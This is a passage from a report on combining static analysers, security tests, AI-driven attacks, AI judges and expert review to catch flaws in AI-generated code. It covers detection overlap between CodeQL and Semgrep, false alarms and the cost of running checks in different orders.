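where *a* is the share of insecure programs that the analyser catches and *b* is the share of its misses that the tests catch. If the misses are independent, *b* equals the tests' overall detection rate of 60%. If both checks look for the same well-known flaws, *b* can be much lower.

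Firouzi and Ghafari's data on GPT-4o's programs show how large this overlap can be. CodeQL caught 34% of the flaws, Semgrep caught 54%, and both caught 30%. If their misses had been independent, at least one tool would have caught 70% of the flaws. Together they caught only 58%, so CodeQL found only about 9% of the flaws that Semgrep missed, roughly a quarter of CodeQL's overall rate. The row for mostly shared misses applies the same reduction to the security tests, lowering *b* from 60% to about 15%.

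Adding a check can make the collection worse if it raises false alarms. Suppose the tests missed exactly the same flaws as the analyser and also failed 20% of the 440 sound programs that remained. They would remove 88 sound programs and no insecure ones, so 180 of the 532 programs left, or 34%, would be insecure.

Teams can reduce false alarms by rejecting a program only when both CodeQL and Semgrep flag it. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, 76% of these shared alarms were correct, compared with 67% for CodeQL alone and 52% for Semgrep alone. But this rule would have missed 70% of the flaws. It may suit warnings that interrupt a developer, but it is a poor final check before release.

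### The order of checks

If any one check can reject a program, the order of the checks affects how much time and computation they take, but not which programs remain. In Pourleyli and colleagues' study, Bandit and Semgrep examined all 1,355 programs in the original collection in 77 seconds, while the AI model's search and attacks took almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens for the 654 that remained. The researchers therefore recommend running static analysis first and saving attacks for the programs that seem most likely to have a flaw.

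None of these studies compares complete sequences of checks, but their results suggest different orders for different kinds of code:

- For short scripts, functional tests and static analysis should come first because they are cheap. Security tests can then examine the programs that pass, especially those that handle passwords, files or untrusted input.
- For C and C++, it makes sense to start with functional tests and sanitizers, which can use the same inputs. Mahmud and colleagues recommend model checking only for critical code. It could help with integer arithmetic, where ordinary analysers missed almost all of the flaws that Blain and Noiseux had proved.
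- For web services with accounts or payments, static analysis can find exposed passwords cheaply, but security tests should use several accounts and simultaneous requests. An expert should then review access rights and payments even if no tool has raised an alarm.

The last recommendation matters because sending experts only the flagged programs, as teams may be tempted to do, would help sort the 380 alarms in the illustration but leave all 180 missed flaws in place. Experts cannot read everything, so it makes sense to choose some programs by the harm a flaw could cause instead of by the number of alarms.

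Some AI repair work already uses a similar order. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a system that first checks whether the failing test now passes, then has an AI judge assess the patch's quality, and then runs wider automatic checks. People review only the patches that pass every step. This saves reviewers time, but they never see a good patch that the AI judge wrongly rejects.

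### Where the advocates disagree

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) used static analysis because running code may require a database or other setup, and the results can vary with the environment. Static analysis can also be accurate when its rules fit the task. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL disagreed with manual inspection on only three of 40 programs, using queries that earlier researchers had checked and corrected for those tasks. CodeQL did much better here than in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, but few projects have queries prepared for each task.

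Pourleyli and colleagues prefer evidence from a successful attack, because it shows that a flaw has consequences. But their model failed to exploit 208 of its 394 suspected flaws, and they do not count these as false alarms, since a different attack or environment might have succeeded. An analyser's warning about such a flaw could therefore still be worth acting on.

Firouzi and Ghafari want experts to make the final decision, but experts can disagree too. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers whether 50 programs were secure, and the engineers agreed on only 33. One called 30 programs secure and the other 17, so they differed mainly in how strict they were. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed far more often, but they had to look for only one named flaw in each program. Experts may be more consistent when a team tells them which attacks matter, but they could also become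 more likely to overlook other attacks.

AI judges could make review cheaper, but they can flag too much code as insecure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), a later version of the study by Dai and colleagues, found that two older models reported far more insecure code than three static analysers did. Many of the models' reports were false, including one of a logging flaw in a program that did no logging.
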